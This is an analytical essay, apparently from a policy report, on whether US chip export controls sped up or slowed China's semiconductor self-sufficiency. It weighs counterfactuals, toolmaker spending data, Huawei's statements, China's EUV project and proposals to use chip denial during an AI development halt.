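The dates for China suggest that denial will keep delaying its progress for some time before any acceleration. Country-wide controls would reach the ten-year mark in 2032. If Epoch AI's forecasts for Chinese lithography and memory are right, d will stay high for AI chips for the rest of this decade. In that case, if decisive AI arrived before 2030, the controls would still be holding China back, and the case for later acceleration would depend mostly on what happens in the 2030s.

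### Holding back outsiders during a halt

Some researchers want governments to stop work on the most dangerous AI, at least for a time. Countries that agreed would have to deal with those that refused, and denying them chips is one way. The date when an outsider could train a dangerous model on chips it makes itself or already owns matters far more to such a coalition than the outsider's budget or rate of improvement.

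In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead the coalition. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, track AI chips, and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. They would also deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement.

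Denial would be much tighter under this plan than under today's controls. China would be one of the countries withholding chips, so an outsider could not turn to Huawei when Nvidia was unavailable. But a limit of 10^24 operations is low; DeepSeek used more than three times as much to train V3 in 2024. If a good AI chip can do 10^15 operations a second and a cluster achieves 40% of its theoretical speed, 290 chips would reach the limit in 100 days. A smuggler could supply that many, so a coalition enforcing the limit on outsiders would need to find existing chips as well as stop new sales.

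For a larger model, the outsider would need its own factories. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10^27 operations at first, which means about 290,000 of the same chips for 100 days. The outsider starts with no chips and makes a fixed number each year, while better training methods reduce the compute needed. The time until it can train the model depends on both:

| Home-made chips a year | Compute needed halves every 8 months | Compute needed halves every 2 years |
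|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.4 years | 5.0 years |
| 20,000 | 1.9 years | 3.8 years |

RAND cites eight months as the historical rate. In this example, doubling chip production brings the date forward by between six months and a little over a year, while slower progress in training methods delays it by about two years or more. This supports MIRI's decision to restrict research as well as chips, although inspectors would find research much harder to monitor than factories. An outsider with a large budget but no way to make advanced chips would not appear in the table.

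*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposes a narrower use of denial. Its main purpose is to keep advanced AI chips from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would control the chips much as they control the materials for nuclear weapons, with licences and a record of where each chip is. To restrain great powers, the paper relies on the threat of sabotage. A state that tried to dominate the world through superintelligence could expect its rivals to disable the project by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by striking its data centres.

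This division of labour fits the model. A terrorist group cannot build a chip industry however much it spends, so its conversion loss is close to total and extra effort does not help it. A large state can eventually build one, so denying it chips delays its AI capability, and a coalition would need another plan for when that delay ended.

Suppliers inside the coalition might also shorten the time an outsider needs to build a dangerous model. In the 1970s, CoCom's members requested thousands of exceptions a year. The Japanese manufacturer Toshiba at first refused to sell the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. The machines helped Soviet shipyards make quieter submarine propellers. Selling an outsider a single lithography machine, for example, could speed its progress toward a dangerous model more than several years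 of its own spending.

A coalition could try to recruit the outsider instead. In June 2016, two and a half years after its engine first worked, India joined the missile control regime that the United States had invoked to deny it the technology. Members of a missile regime can wait to admit a country until after it has mastered the technology, but countries trying to prevent the first dangerous AI model would have to persuade the outsider to join before it succeeded.

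## The missing comparison: China without the restrictions

ISRO's estimate of how long the imported cryogenic engine technology would take gives a rough idea of how India would have fared without the denial. Any claim that the US controls sped China up or slowed it down needs a similar estimate for China. CSIS's paper on localisation says the controls "clearly accelerated" China's drive for self-reliance, and CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* says they are "turbocharging" the removal of American tools. But CSIS's paper on equipment makers warns against such certainty about what would have happened otherwise.

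### With the denial, minus without it

The effect of a denial on China's yearly chip spending, for example, is what China spent minus what it would have spent in the same year without the denial. The second amount is the counterfactual. In a drug trial, patients who don't get the drug show roughly what would have happened to the others without it. China has no such comparison group, because the controls applied to the whole country.

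"Without the denial" also has no fixed meaning until one says which denial, from which date, and what the United States would have done instead. It might have sold freely, made threats but kept selling, or restricted only some products. Suppose that a country's toolmakers would produce the following after several years:

| What the rival does | Output of domestic toolmakers |
|---|---|
| Sells freely and makes no threats | 10 |
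| Threatens and punishes single companies, but otherwise sells | 16 |
| Imposes country-wide controls | 14 |

In this invented example, the country-wide controls raised output by 4 compared with free sale and lowered it by 2 compared with threats alone. Whether the controls helped domestic toolmakers therefore depends on which alternative they are compared with. The pattern matches CSIS's account, in which the early measures brought Chinese toolmakers customers and the 2022 rules cut off their foreign help.

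The realistic alternative to the October 2022 rules is the policy they replaced, rather than free sale. Long before the ZTE case, American policy was to sell China older chipmaking equipment and keep the newest for allies, as a US government review stated in 2002. The equipment China could buy improved over time but stayed some years behind the frontier. The 2022 rules were meant to hold the limits fixed, so that China would fall further behind as the rest of the world advanced. Their effect, compared with the old policy, would therefore be small in the first months and grow each year.

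The effect of unrestricted sales also depends on when they start. CSIS argues that no change in American policy could now persuade China to stop replacing American tools. If so, an offer of unrestricted sales in 2022 would not have restored the conditions of 2017. Chinese chipmakers would have bought the machines but kept looking for substitutes, because they remembered the 2018 American ban on sales to ZTE.

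### A rise of 15, of which at most 7 counts

Suppose a country spends 10 on chips in the year before a denial and 25 five years later. It is tempting to credit the denial with the whole rise of 15. But spending had already been growing by 12.5% a year, which would have taken it to 18. If that trend would have held, at most 7 of the 15 is additional effort, and anything else new that raised spending has to come out of the 7. If an AI boom added 4, for example, the denial added 3:

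| Part of the final 25 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Spending before the denial | 10 |
| Growth on the earlier trend | 8 |
| AI boom | 4 |
| Denial | 3 |

Estimates of how much the denial raised spending must also account for new causes that lowered it. Rhodium Group's *China’s Next-Generation Industrial Policy* describes slower economic growth, rising pressure on public budgets and weakening private investment in China. Without the denial, these might have pulled spending below its old trend. If so, the denial raised spending by more than the difference between actual spending and that trend.

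Predicted spending depends partly on the choice of trend. Spending grew 12.5%, or about 1.1, in the last year before the denial. A single year of data fits steady growth of 12.5% a year and steady increases of 1.1 a year equally well. Increases of 1.1 a year would bring spending to 15.6, leaving up to 9.4 to attribute to the denial and other new causes.

### Anticipation: 800 people at YMTC

The memory chipmaker YMTC began working to reduce its reliance on American technology in 2019, before any significant control applied to it. More than 800 people tried to trace the origin of everything the company used, down to the screws and bearings in its machines. Two years later they had still not finished, according to KrASIA's *US-China tech war*, a republished Nikkei Asia report.

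YMTC later denied the report, according to the South China Morning Post. But in September 2020, when more than 80% of YMTC's equipment still came from the United States and Japan, one of its vice presidents said publicly that there were too few Chinese alternatives to replace it all, according to TechCentral's *China’s top memory chip maker can’t wean itself off US gear* (2020).

CSIS lists YMTC among the companies that the October 2022 rules set back by years. Suppose YMTC had nobody on this work in 2017, 800 people in 2021 and 900 in 2023 (only the 800 comes from the report). If we measure the change from 2021 to 2023, we attribute 100 people to the controls, but if we start from 2017, we attribute all 900. Starting from 2021 treats a reaction to American threats as ordinary Chinese behaviour, so it understates the effect of American policy as a whole. It may still be the right starting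 date for measuring only what the October 2022 rules added.

Stockpiling also distorts sales figures for the years after a control. Bernstein calculates that ASML's sales in China grew by 32% a year from 2018 to 2024 and KLA's by 28%. Sales at both companies then fell by somewhat under 10% in 2025, although they had very little Chinese competition. Bernstein infers that customers had brought purchases forward. Anyone who compared 2025 with 2024 alone might have attributed the fall to the latest rules or to Chinese toolmakers.

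### Reverse causation: controls as a reply to China's plans

China's plans also helped bring about the controls. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, which the US Chamber of Commerce commissioned, recounts that in 2018 the United States put tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods and explicitly cited industries in the Made in China 2025 plan. It also tightened export controls and screening of foreign investment. According to CSIS, the Biden administration later judged that China would pursue independence in chips whatever Washington did, so it tried to make that strategy fail.

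Comparing restricted technologies with unrestricted ones can mislead if Washington chooses what to restrict based on China's plans. Suppose China decides to triple its spending on ten technologies, and Washington restricts those ten because of that decision. A few years later, a researcher finds that spending tripled on the restricted technologies and stayed flat on the others. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the controls caused the increase, even though China had decided on it before they were imposed.

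This problem is smaller for the ZTE order. Washington cut ZTE off after finding that it had broken a 2017 settlement over sanctions offences, so the timing depended on ZTE's conduct and had little to do with China's spending on chips. That makes April 2018 a better date than October 2022 for studying how China reacts to a denial. However, the United States also imposed tariffs on the plan's industries in 2018, so any later change could be a reaction to the order or the tariffs.

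### A common cause: the AI boom

ChatGPT was released soon after the October 2022 export controls, so a comparison of Chinese spending before and after that autumn captures the effects of both the AI boom and the controls. The boom was at least as strong in countries that faced no restrictions. American technology companies set aside $725 billion for AI in 2026, about six times the average annual spending on computing networks that Chinese planners expect up to 2030, though the two figures don't cover quite the same things.

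Growth rates are a better test than totals, and recent ones are available for toolmakers in both countries. Naura, one of China's leading toolmakers, increased its revenue by 24.9% in the first half of 2026, according to Zhitong Finance's *North China Chuang (002371.SZ) announced semi-annual results* (2026), whose title partly translates Naura's Chinese name. The American toolmaker Applied Materials (2026) reported almost the same growth and attributed the demand to AI. The other figures come from finanzen.at's *Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment A informierte über die jüngsten Quartalsergebnisse* (2026), on the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, and from the industry association SEMI (2026).

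| | Period | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Naura (China), revenue | First half of 2026 | 24.9% |
| Applied Materials (US), revenue | Quarter to 26 July 2026 | 25% |
| AMEC (China), revenue | Third quarter of 2026 | 17.2% |
| All chipmaking equipment worldwide, billings | Third quarter of 2026 | 45% |

The periods and currencies differ, and Applied Materials also sells to China. But the controls aren't needed to explain why a Chinese toolmaker grew by a quarter in a year when the whole industry was growing at least that fast.

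The boom explains 2025 less well. Mainland China bought $49.3 billion of chipmaking equipment that year, about the same as in 2024, according to SEMI data in China Securities Journal (2026). Yet in *半导体设备2025年报&2026年一季报总结*, the brokerage analysts 周 and 李 (2026) calculate that 14 listed Chinese toolmakers increased their combined revenue by 35%. When the market isn't growing, domestic toolmakers can sell more at home only by taking sales from foreign toolmakers. Denial or the fear of it could have caused that, but so could Beijing's orders to buy Chinese products or better Chinese machines.

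The same analysts estimate that the Chinese share of the market rose only from 20% to 22%, far below CSIS's 35%, so the shift was probably smaller than CSIS's figure implies. If the lower estimate is right, much of the extra revenue must have come from elsewhere, such as selling equipment to other industries or buying other companies.

The two causes also reinforce each other. Xinhua's *Tackling Technologies, Researching New Products, Expanding Markets* (2026) names both faster localisation and surging AI demand as the background to Chinese toolmakers' results. Suppose the boom raises equipment orders from 40 to 100, and denial raises the domestic share from 20% to 50%. Denial then adds 30 to domestic toolmakers' orders (30% of 100), compared with 12 (30% of 40) without the boom. The extra 18 depends on both causes, so it can't be attributed to either one alone.

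### Research spending at Chinese toolmakers

CSIS's figures for research spending at eight Chinese toolmakers, which run to 2024, test the acceleration claim on national data. Spending began growing fast in 2015, when China published Made in China 2025, and its growth slowed after 2021. CSIS therefore concludes that the figures do not fit a simple story in which export controls caused a boom.

周 and 李 have figures up to early 2026 for their group of 14, which overlaps with CSIS's eight but isn't the same:

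| Year | Research spending (billion yuan) | Growth | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.38 | | 21.5% |
| 2021 | 5.62 | 66% | 23.3% |
| 2022 | 7.57 | 35% | 20.6% |
| 2023 | 9.80 | 29% | 20.2% |
| 2024 | 13.29 | 36% | 19.9% |
| 2025 | 17.78 | 34% | 19.8% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 3.98 | 32% | 18.3% |

Growth roughly halved after 2021, which agrees with CSIS, and then settled at about a third a year. It did not jump after October 2022. The first full year under the country-wide rules, 2023, had the slowest growth of any full year in the table.

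That doesn't settle what the rules did, because the answer depends on the trend they interrupted. Three simple ways of extending the figures for 2020 to 2022 give three different results for 2025:

| If spending after 2022 had kept | Expected in 2025 (billion yuan) | Actual minus expected |
|---|---|---|
| The average yearly rise in yuan of 2020–22 | 13.9 | +3.9 |
| The growth rate of 2022 | 18.5 | −0.8 |
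| The average growth rate of 2020–22 | 25.4 | −7.6 |

The same accounts can therefore support an estimate that research spending in 2025 was 28% higher than it would have been without the rules, about the same, or 30% lower. The last estimate is the least believable, because few industries can keep growing by 50% a year. But two years of growth are a poor basis for any of the three, and because those years came after the ZTE, Huawei and SMIC cases, they probably already reflect some reaction to American pressure. None of the estimates removes the effect of the AI boom on spending.

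The last column of the first table shows that the companies put a slightly smaller share of their revenue into research in 2025 than in 2020, so their research spending grew because their sales grew. If the controls raised research spending, they probably did so by bringing these companies customers, which fits CSIS's account of why localisation picked up.

Both sets of figures have weaknesses. Naura gets about 18% of its revenue from equipment for batteries and solar cells, according to industry sources who spoke to CSIS, and its accounts don't list research on that equipment separately. Brokers chose the group of 14 companies in 2026, so it probably leans towards companies that had done well. One company can also have a large effect on the group's total. AMEC raised its research spending by 52% in 2025, to 3.74 billion yuan, according to TrendForce, and that rise accounts for more than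 a quarter of the group's increase.

The most serious gap is Huawei, whose equipment subsidiaries publish no such accounts. CSIS cites an EUV patent application and the hiring of a former ASML employee as signs that Huawei is investing heavily in lithography. Few companies have lost more to the controls, so the data may omit the largest response to them.

### Solar cells, electric cars and chip tools

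Chinese industry has not advanced most where the United States restricted most, which counts against the idea that denial drives progress. CSIS points to solar cells, where China dominates both the product and the machines that make it, although the United States never controlled exports of those machines. Naura makes equipment for both solar cells and chips, and the solar equipment is similar but simpler.

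The American company Tesla helped build China's electric car industry. It made a major push into Chinese manufacturing in late 2018 and worked closely with local suppliers, which now also sell to its competitors. By November 2024, more than 95% of the parts for its Shanghai factory came from within China, according to a state-run newspaper that CSIS quotes. High-speed trains had followed a similar course earlier. Foreign manufacturers had to work with Chinese partners to bid for contracts from 2004 to 2006, and by 2009 domestic makers had about 85% of the Chinese market, according to Rhodium.

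Bernstein judged in 2024 that China would probably beat the targets it set in 2015 for designing and manufacturing chips but might miss those for chipmaking equipment and materials. CSIS concludes that the complexity of a market and its technology predicts Chinese progress better than the strictness of the controls.

Washington restricted advanced chips and the tools to make them partly because they are so hard to replace, which biases a comparison between China's progress in restricted and unrestricted sectors. Suppose an easy technology improves by 30 points without controls, while a hard one improves by 8 under controls and would have improved by 5 without them. The controls added 3 points to the hard technology's progress, but a comparison between the two sectors would suggest that they slowed it.

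CSIS attributes the contrast with solar cells to the far greater complexity of chip tools. That difference makes solar cells a poor guide to how China would have done in chip tools without controls. Rhodium finds that Chinese companies gained most where production needed a lot of capital, where demand was large (often with state support), or where a new industry had no established leader. Electric cars had no leader as entrenched as ASML is in lithography. China still depends heavily on foreign companies for biomedicines and commercial aircraft, which the chip rules don't cover, so such dependence can persist for reasons unrelated to those rules.

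The solar and electric car cases show that China can build a leading industry without being denied technology, but they don't rule out that denial helps China build one where it is imposed.

A better comparison would keep the difficulty of the product roughly constant. Bernstein has one for foreign toolmakers that face strong Chinese competition in etching and depositing thin films. From 2018 to 2024, Japan's Tokyo Electron gained more in China than the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research did. Bernstein attributes this to Chinese factories caring more about getting rid of American machines than about getting rid of foreign ones. This is fairly good evidence that American policy changed what Chinese companies bought, because AI demand alone gives a chipmaker no reason to prefer a Japanese machine. But replacing an American machine with a Japanese one doesn't make a factory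 more self-sufficient. The preference also wasn't absolute, since Lam's sales in China grew by 36% in 2025 while those of most foreign toolmakers slowed.

### What a sound national estimate would need

A researcher would first have to choose which denial to study, when it starts, what alternative to compare it with and which outcome to measure, preferably before seeing the results. The data should begin well before April 2018, so that the trend isn't already a reaction to American pressure. The researcher should also combine several years at the end of the data, because stockpiling moves purchases from one year to another, and would need some estimate of what Huawei spends.

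To separate the effect of the denial from that of the AI boom, researchers can compare China with places that had the boom but were not denied technology. One method, synthetic control, uses a weighted average of several other countries' spending, with weights chosen so that the average moved like China's spending before the denial. The estimated effect is the gap that opens between China's spending and that average afterwards.

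Using other countries to estimate how China's chip industry would have developed without the controls would be hard. Few countries have a large chip industry, and none of those industries resembles China's in size and state support. The controls also affected the comparison countries. CSIS argues that advanced tools that would have gone to China went to the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Europe instead. If $5 billion of purchases moved from China to Taiwan, the gap between the two would change by $10 billion, twice the real effect on China.

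Because of such problems, researchers should report the result as a range and state which trend and comparison countries they chose. They can also test the method by running it again with a false start date for the controls. If it finds a large "effect of the controls" beginning in 2015, three years before the ZTE order, it is picking up the effect of China's own plans.

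## The argument that China would have done it anyway

Many defenders of the US controls see little need to estimate what China would have done without them, because China announced its plans for chips years before the restrictions began. If China was always going to build its own chip industry, the controls can't be blamed for the money it has spent on that industry since 2018.

### Chinese plans before 2018

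The argument relies mainly on four documents:

- 2006: a long-term plan for science and technology called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology and started state "mega projects" to achieve it. CSIS's paper on equipment makers notes that these early policies had less money behind them than later ones.
- June 2014: the State Council's guidelines for the chip industry set a target of mass production at 16 or 14 nm by 2020. The Big Fund followed within months.
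- 2015: Made in China 2025, the industrial plan, came with a technical roadmap that set market shares and deadlines for Chinese suppliers.
- July 2017: a national plan for AI set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

The roadmap was specific about chipmaking tools. By 2020 Chinese firms were to supply half of the equipment for 90 to 32 nm chips and half of the lithography machines for 90 nm. They were to make their own immersion lithography machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. (An immersion machine is an advanced kind of DUV machine that puts a layer of water between the lens and the silicon, which allows finer patterns.)

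All four documents predate the ZTE order of April 2018. The AI plan is the least relevant to chips, since Chinese developers could pursue it with American hardware and mostly did so for years.

### The argument in three steps

Set out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. China wanted independence in chips before the United States began to deny it technology.
2. A state that has a goal pursues it equally hard whether or not a rival denies it technology.
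3. Therefore the denial did not cause China's later investment.

Plans made before a denial are evidence that the government already had the goal, but the argument also requires that it would have made the same effort without the denial. Suppose a government would spend $10 billion a year on chips without a denial and $15 billion with one. Its goal is the same in both cases, and its plans might use the same words, but the denial leads it to spend an additional $5 billion a year.

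FDD makes two claims without separating them. The weaker claim is that the controls did not start China's drive for self-sufficiency, and the old plans are enough to show that. The stronger claim is that Xi's demand for self-reliance is not a response to US policy at all, which would require showing that he demands no more of it now than he would have without that policy.

### Did the goal come before the denial?

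China clearly had the goal before 2018 and had begun to fund it. The Big Fund invested in the toolmaker AMEC in 2015, for example.

CSIS also cites $1.3 billion of state support that Naura received in 2021, noting that this was before the Biden administration's controls. But the United States had already acted against ZTE, Huawei and SMIC by then, so the support could easily have been a reaction to those cases.

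One of FDD's quotations, from the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025, has the same problem. FDD's extracts suggest that priorities had changed by then. The extract from the plan for 2016 to 2020 lists chips as a growth area, along with displays and wearable devices. In the next plan, the government promises research on chip design tools, key equipment and high-purity materials, all of which foreign suppliers could withhold. But two short extracts can't prove much, and Made in China 2025 had already mentioned design tools in 2015.

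A deeper objection is that Western controls on China also predate 2018. CoCom, the Cold War embargo committee, restricted exports to China as well as to the Soviet bloc, and in the 1950s it treated China more strictly. After CoCom closed, Washington still kept the newest chipmaking tools for its allies. In the 2006 plan, the State Council wrote that a country cannot buy core technologies in fields vital to its economy and security, and Chinese leaders had good reason to think so. Even a strategy that predates the 2018 controls may therefore be partly a response to earlier denials.

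China had other motives besides being denied technology, however. The 2015 roadmap lists meeting domestic demand and capturing strategic markets alongside national security. China also built up its solar cell and electric car industries, which the United States did not restrict.

The objection badly weakens the general claim that denial does not make countries try harder, because nobody has seen how China would have planned if foreigners had never denied it technology. It matters much less for judging the rules of October 2022. By then the earlier controls had already had whatever effect they were going to have on Chinese thinking, and American officials could not undo it.

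### Does denial make a country try harder?

Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at CSIS, rejects the second step. In *How America's War on Chinese Tech Backfired* (Foreign Affairs, 2024), he gave an "emphatic no" to the idea that China would have pursued self-reliance in the same way without the American measures. CSIS's *Defensive Measures Against China* also accepts that China has long wanted self-reliance, but counters with evidence about which industries Beijing prioritised, how much support it gave them and how willing Chinese companies were to take part.

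Miles Evers writes in Lawfare's *Why the United States Is Losing the Tech War With China* that rising powers typically respond to a cut-off by subsidising their own industries. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* adds that countries either build a domestic industry or find another technology that does the job. But this pattern can't show how much of the subsidy the cut-off caused, because rising powers often subsidise industry when nobody has cut them off, as China did in 2014.

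The best evidence against the second step is that, before 2018, Chinese companies generally did not share the government's goal and kept buying foreign chips. CSIS's paper on localisation concludes that the controls may be achieving what decades of industrial policy could not, because they gave customers their own reason to buy from Chinese suppliers.

Lu Feng, a Peking University professor who supports Chinese self-reliance, expected this. In *Faced with Technology Decoupling by the United States*, he argues that China needs a closed domestic supply chain in which its chip companies buy from and sell to one another. He thinks the US controls make it easier for companies to choose such a supply chain.

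The second step treats China as a single actor with a single goal. A ban may not change how much a ministry wants independence, but it gives a phone maker that cared only about price and quality a reason to want it too. If the additional effort comes mainly from companies, evidence that Beijing's plans stayed the same won't show it.

Gregory Allen, who wrote CSIS's paper on equipment makers, defends something like the second step with a thought experiment. If the United States offered to sell China as many nuclear submarines as it wanted, China would buy them but would not expect the sales to last. It would take the submarines apart, pass what it learned to its own shipyards and keep funding those shipyards. Allen argues that China's leaders see chipmaking tools as strategic in the same way, so American sales would not persuade them to stop developing their own.

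The comparison fits the government better than the companies. A navy is the only customer for nuclear submarines, and its government can keep ordering from a poor domestic shipyard for decades. Chipmaking tools have commercial customers, who lose money if the tools are bad. If those customers can buy from ASML or Applied Materials without risk, Chinese toolmakers lose orders even though the state's intentions have not changed.

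Allen doesn't hold the second step in its strict form. He accepts that the controls made the government and companies more eager to build up local toolmakers, and he quotes Tencent chairman Pony Ma, who said in May 2018 that the ZTE case had shown how little mobile payment was worth without chips and operating systems. Allen also counts Chinese investment in domestic suppliers among the drawbacks of half-hearted controls, which makes sense only if the controls affected that investment.

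Allen and Kennedy disagree mainly about what a stronger desire to localise achieves. Faster localisation also requires parts, expertise and experience, and the controls took some of these away, so a company can want a domestic supplier far more than before and still have to wait longer for a good one. Allen writes that earlier US measures reversed Chinese progress in smartphone chip design and in NAND, the kind of memory that stores data when the power is off.

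This reply defends the controls against the charge that they sped up self-sufficiency, but anyone who accepts it concedes much of the point about effort and can no longer say that China would have done all of this anyway.

CSIS's paper on localisation reports that China's chip output fell by 9.8% in 2022, following the imposition of the controls, but this figure fits neither side's argument well. The country-wide rules came in October, so they can't have caused a fall during the first nine months of that year. Weak demand for phones and computers is a likelier cause of much of the decline.

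Ye Tianchun, a vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, gave a more useful account of the old plans and the new pressure. He told China Electronics News in May 2021 that China could fix some of its weak points within two or three years, but only because it had been building up knowledge for more than a decade. He said some products had fallen just short and needed one more push.

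If so, the state's earlier investment and the later denial each needed the other to have this effect. Without the earlier research there would have been no Chinese machine to buy, and one that was nearly good enough in 2018 could find customers once the foreign machine became risky to rely on. Denial may not work the same way on a country with no such stock of half-finished products. Ye speaks for the industry that received the money, so he had a reason to praise the plans, but his claim also fits the low domestic share of the market before 2018.

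### Witnesses with something to gain

Executives on both sides of the Pacific have said that the controls helped China. In an October 2026 interview, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, asked The New York Times to pass on "our thanks" to Donald Trump, according to Stan's *Huawei’s Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (2026). That June, Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, had said he was "grateful" to the Americans for enabling China's chip supply chain to grow, according to OKDiario's *Washington tried to slow China’s chips* (2026). TechRadar's *Huawei's chairman officially thanks the US government* reports the same remarks.

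Huawei's executives know more about the company than almost anyone, but they would also like Washington to believe that its restrictions are useless, because it might then drop them. At home, a story of triumph over foreign pressure helps Huawei sell phones and chips. Their thanks for the controls may be partly sincere, since the controls weaken Nvidia, Huawei's strongest competitor in China. But the same controls can hurt Chinese AI developers, who have to use slower chips.

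Xu's claim is also narrower than the headlines suggest. He said that without American pressure China would not have done "something like this", meaning Huawei's new ideas for chip design, including LogicFolding. According to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026), this technique abandons the usual flat circuit layout to shorten the wires. Richard Yu, another Huawei executive, presented it as a way to make up for the lack of EUV machines. Xu is very probably right that Huawei would not have needed such a workaround if TSMC had gone on making its chips. That shows the denial changed what Huawei's engineers worked on, but not that Huawei has better chips than it would otherwise have had.

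The same goes for Xu's most impressive number. Huawei put 381 different chips into mass production in six years, according to AFPBB News' *ファーウェイ輪番CEO 米国の制裁へ「感謝」を表明*, which carried a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. Huawei already had a wide range of chips before 2019 but relied heavily on TSMC to make them. Without a count for the previous six years, we can't tell from this figure whether Huawei's designers sped up, though it is some evidence that Huawei now has a supply chain it can use.

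Ren has been less triumphant at other times. In October 2024 he called American technologies and tools "very good" and noted that competitors outside the sanctions could still use them, according to Fortune (2024). In June 2025, after Washington had warned companies not to use Huawei's AI chips, he said that the United States exaggerated Huawei's achievements and that the company's best single chip was a generation behind, according to The Star's *Huawei founder Ren remains optimistic despite US curbs* (2025). Modesty can also help Huawei, because a competitor that seems weak is a less urgent target for new restrictions.

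Huawei's financial results are also mixed. Its revenue reached $82.2 billion in the first nine months of 2024, but its profit fell by almost 14%. It now spends more than $27 billion a year on research, according to Stan. *Hard Then, Harder Now* judges that Huawei came back from the first Trump administration's measures "arguably stronger". Those measures applied to one rich company with a large research staff, so its recovery is weak evidence of how smaller Chinese firms would fare.

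Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the export controls "a failure" at a trade fair in Taipei in May 2025. He has long argued that Chinese companies which can't buy American chips have more reason to build their own. He also had much to gain from a change of policy, because Nvidia had just disclosed a possible charge of $5.5 billion on the H20, the chip it had designed for China, after Washington restricted its sale. His economic reasoning could still be right, and it fits how Chinese customers have behaved. But it concerns only their incentives, and "a failure" could mean anything from controls that made no difference to controls that helped China.

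Their testimony is evidence against the idea that denial changed nothing, but it can't show how much changed. The American officials who say that China's effort was already at its maximum have the opposite interest, and their opinion is no better a measure.

### EUV: the 2015 deadline and the prototype of 2025

The extreme ultraviolet (EUV) project allows a rough check of this argument, because China set a target date for it before the United States intervened. An EUV machine fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second. This turns the tin into plasma, which gives off EUV light, and extremely precise mirrors focus that light.

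Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen finished a prototype machine that generates EUV light in early 2025. The machine fills almost an entire factory floor and had not made a working chip by December 2025. Some of its parts come from older ASML machines, and the team that built it includes former ASML engineers, some working under false names. Huawei coordinates the wider effort, which involves companies, institutes and thousands of engineers.

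Some evidence suggests that denial increased this effort. Reuters' sources describe the prototype as the result of a six-year government initiative, which would have begun in about 2019. Huawei went on the Entity List that year, and Washington had begun pressing the Dutch to block EUV sales a year earlier. China's drive to recruit chip experts from abroad, with signing bonuses starting at 3 million yuan ($420,000), also dates from 2019. It is hard to imagine Huawei organising such a project if it could still have bought all its chips from TSMC.

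The machine may not arrive any sooner, however. The 2015 roadmap required domestic production of EUV machines before 2030. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) reports two forecasts that fall past that deadline, one from Langdao Silex, a start-up that has built a light source, and one from outside experts.

| Forecast | Date | Compared with the end of 2029 |
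|---|---|---|
| Government goal: the prototype makes working chips | 2028 | 1 to 2 years earlier |
| People close to the project: the same | 2030 | Up to a year later |
| Langdao Silex: its light source is on the market | October 2029 to October 2031 | Between 2 months earlier and 22 months later |
| Outside experts: a commercially viable machine | After October 2036, if ever | Nearly 7 years later or more |

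The government's own goal is the only date clearly earlier than the roadmap's, but it is for a prototype that prints a working chip, not for a machine that a factory can use. ASML had its first working prototype in 2001 and told Reuters that the first commercial chips came in 2019. If China needed only half as long, it would reach commercial production in 2034. It may well be quicker than ASML was, since it knows that the technology works and has ASML's machines to copy. Even so, on these dates China would beat the deadline set in 2015 by two years at most, and it is more likely to miss it.

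But the roadmap is a target, and China might have missed it by more without the denial. Its record in lithography suggests this. China was supposed to make its own immersion machines before 2025, but mass production began only in July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, which relies on an unnamed source. The manufacturer planned to build about five machines that year and 20 in 2027. ASML makes about 130 a year (James 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*).

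If Chinese chipmakers had been able to buy EUV machines from ASML, they would have had little reason to help a domestic supplier catch up. If the Chinese machine would then have arrived in 2040 but instead arrives in 2035, the denial will have sped it up by five years, even though the machine missed its deadline by more than five years. No public evidence establishes when China would have had its own machine under free trade, so an acceleration this large remains possible.

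For advanced chips, though, the relevant comparison is with the ASML machine that SMIC had ordered. If that sale had gone through in 2019, SMIC could have started learning to use EUV nine years before the government's target date for the prototype. The people Reuters spoke to said that export restrictions had slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. Their admission is more convincing because they work on the project and so have reason to be proud of it.

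The project also fits poorly with one of the stronger claims for acceleration. CSIS's paper on localisation argues that the US measures are more successful at producing true Chinese innovation than reverse engineering, and mentions the Shenzhen machine among China's advances. But Reuters reports that the builders reverse-engineered ASML's machines, and that around 100 recent graduates disassemble and reassemble parts from lithography machines.

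Announcements of progress also warrant some caution. Two South Korean engineering professors told Jo that publicity about Chinese prototypes may serve to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless, show results for state funding and attract more of it. The light source from Langdao Silex still falls far short of what a commercial machine needs.

### Sunway TaihuLight

A much older example, from supercomputing, seems to show denial backfiring. In February 2015 the US Commerce Department put four Chinese supercomputing organisations on the Entity List because of suspected links to nuclear weapons work, which stopped Intel from supplying chips for their machines. In June 2016 a Chinese computer called Sunway TaihuLight took first place in the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. It performed 93 × 10^15 operations a second and used about 41,000 Chinese-designed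 processors.

The two events are only 16 months apart, which is too little time to design a new processor, manufacture tens of thousands of them, build the computer and get it running. The work must have begun earlier. The designers have not published an exact start date for this processor, but its family goes back to about 2006, and a machine called Sunway BlueLight was running on an earlier member in 2011. One of the mega projects in the 2006 plan was for high-end general-purpose processors, so China had been funding such work long before the Intel ban.

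TaihuLight was in Wuxi, at a centre that was not among the four organisations on the list. China would have built the machine without the ban, though the ban may have persuaded officials to finish it faster or give it more money.

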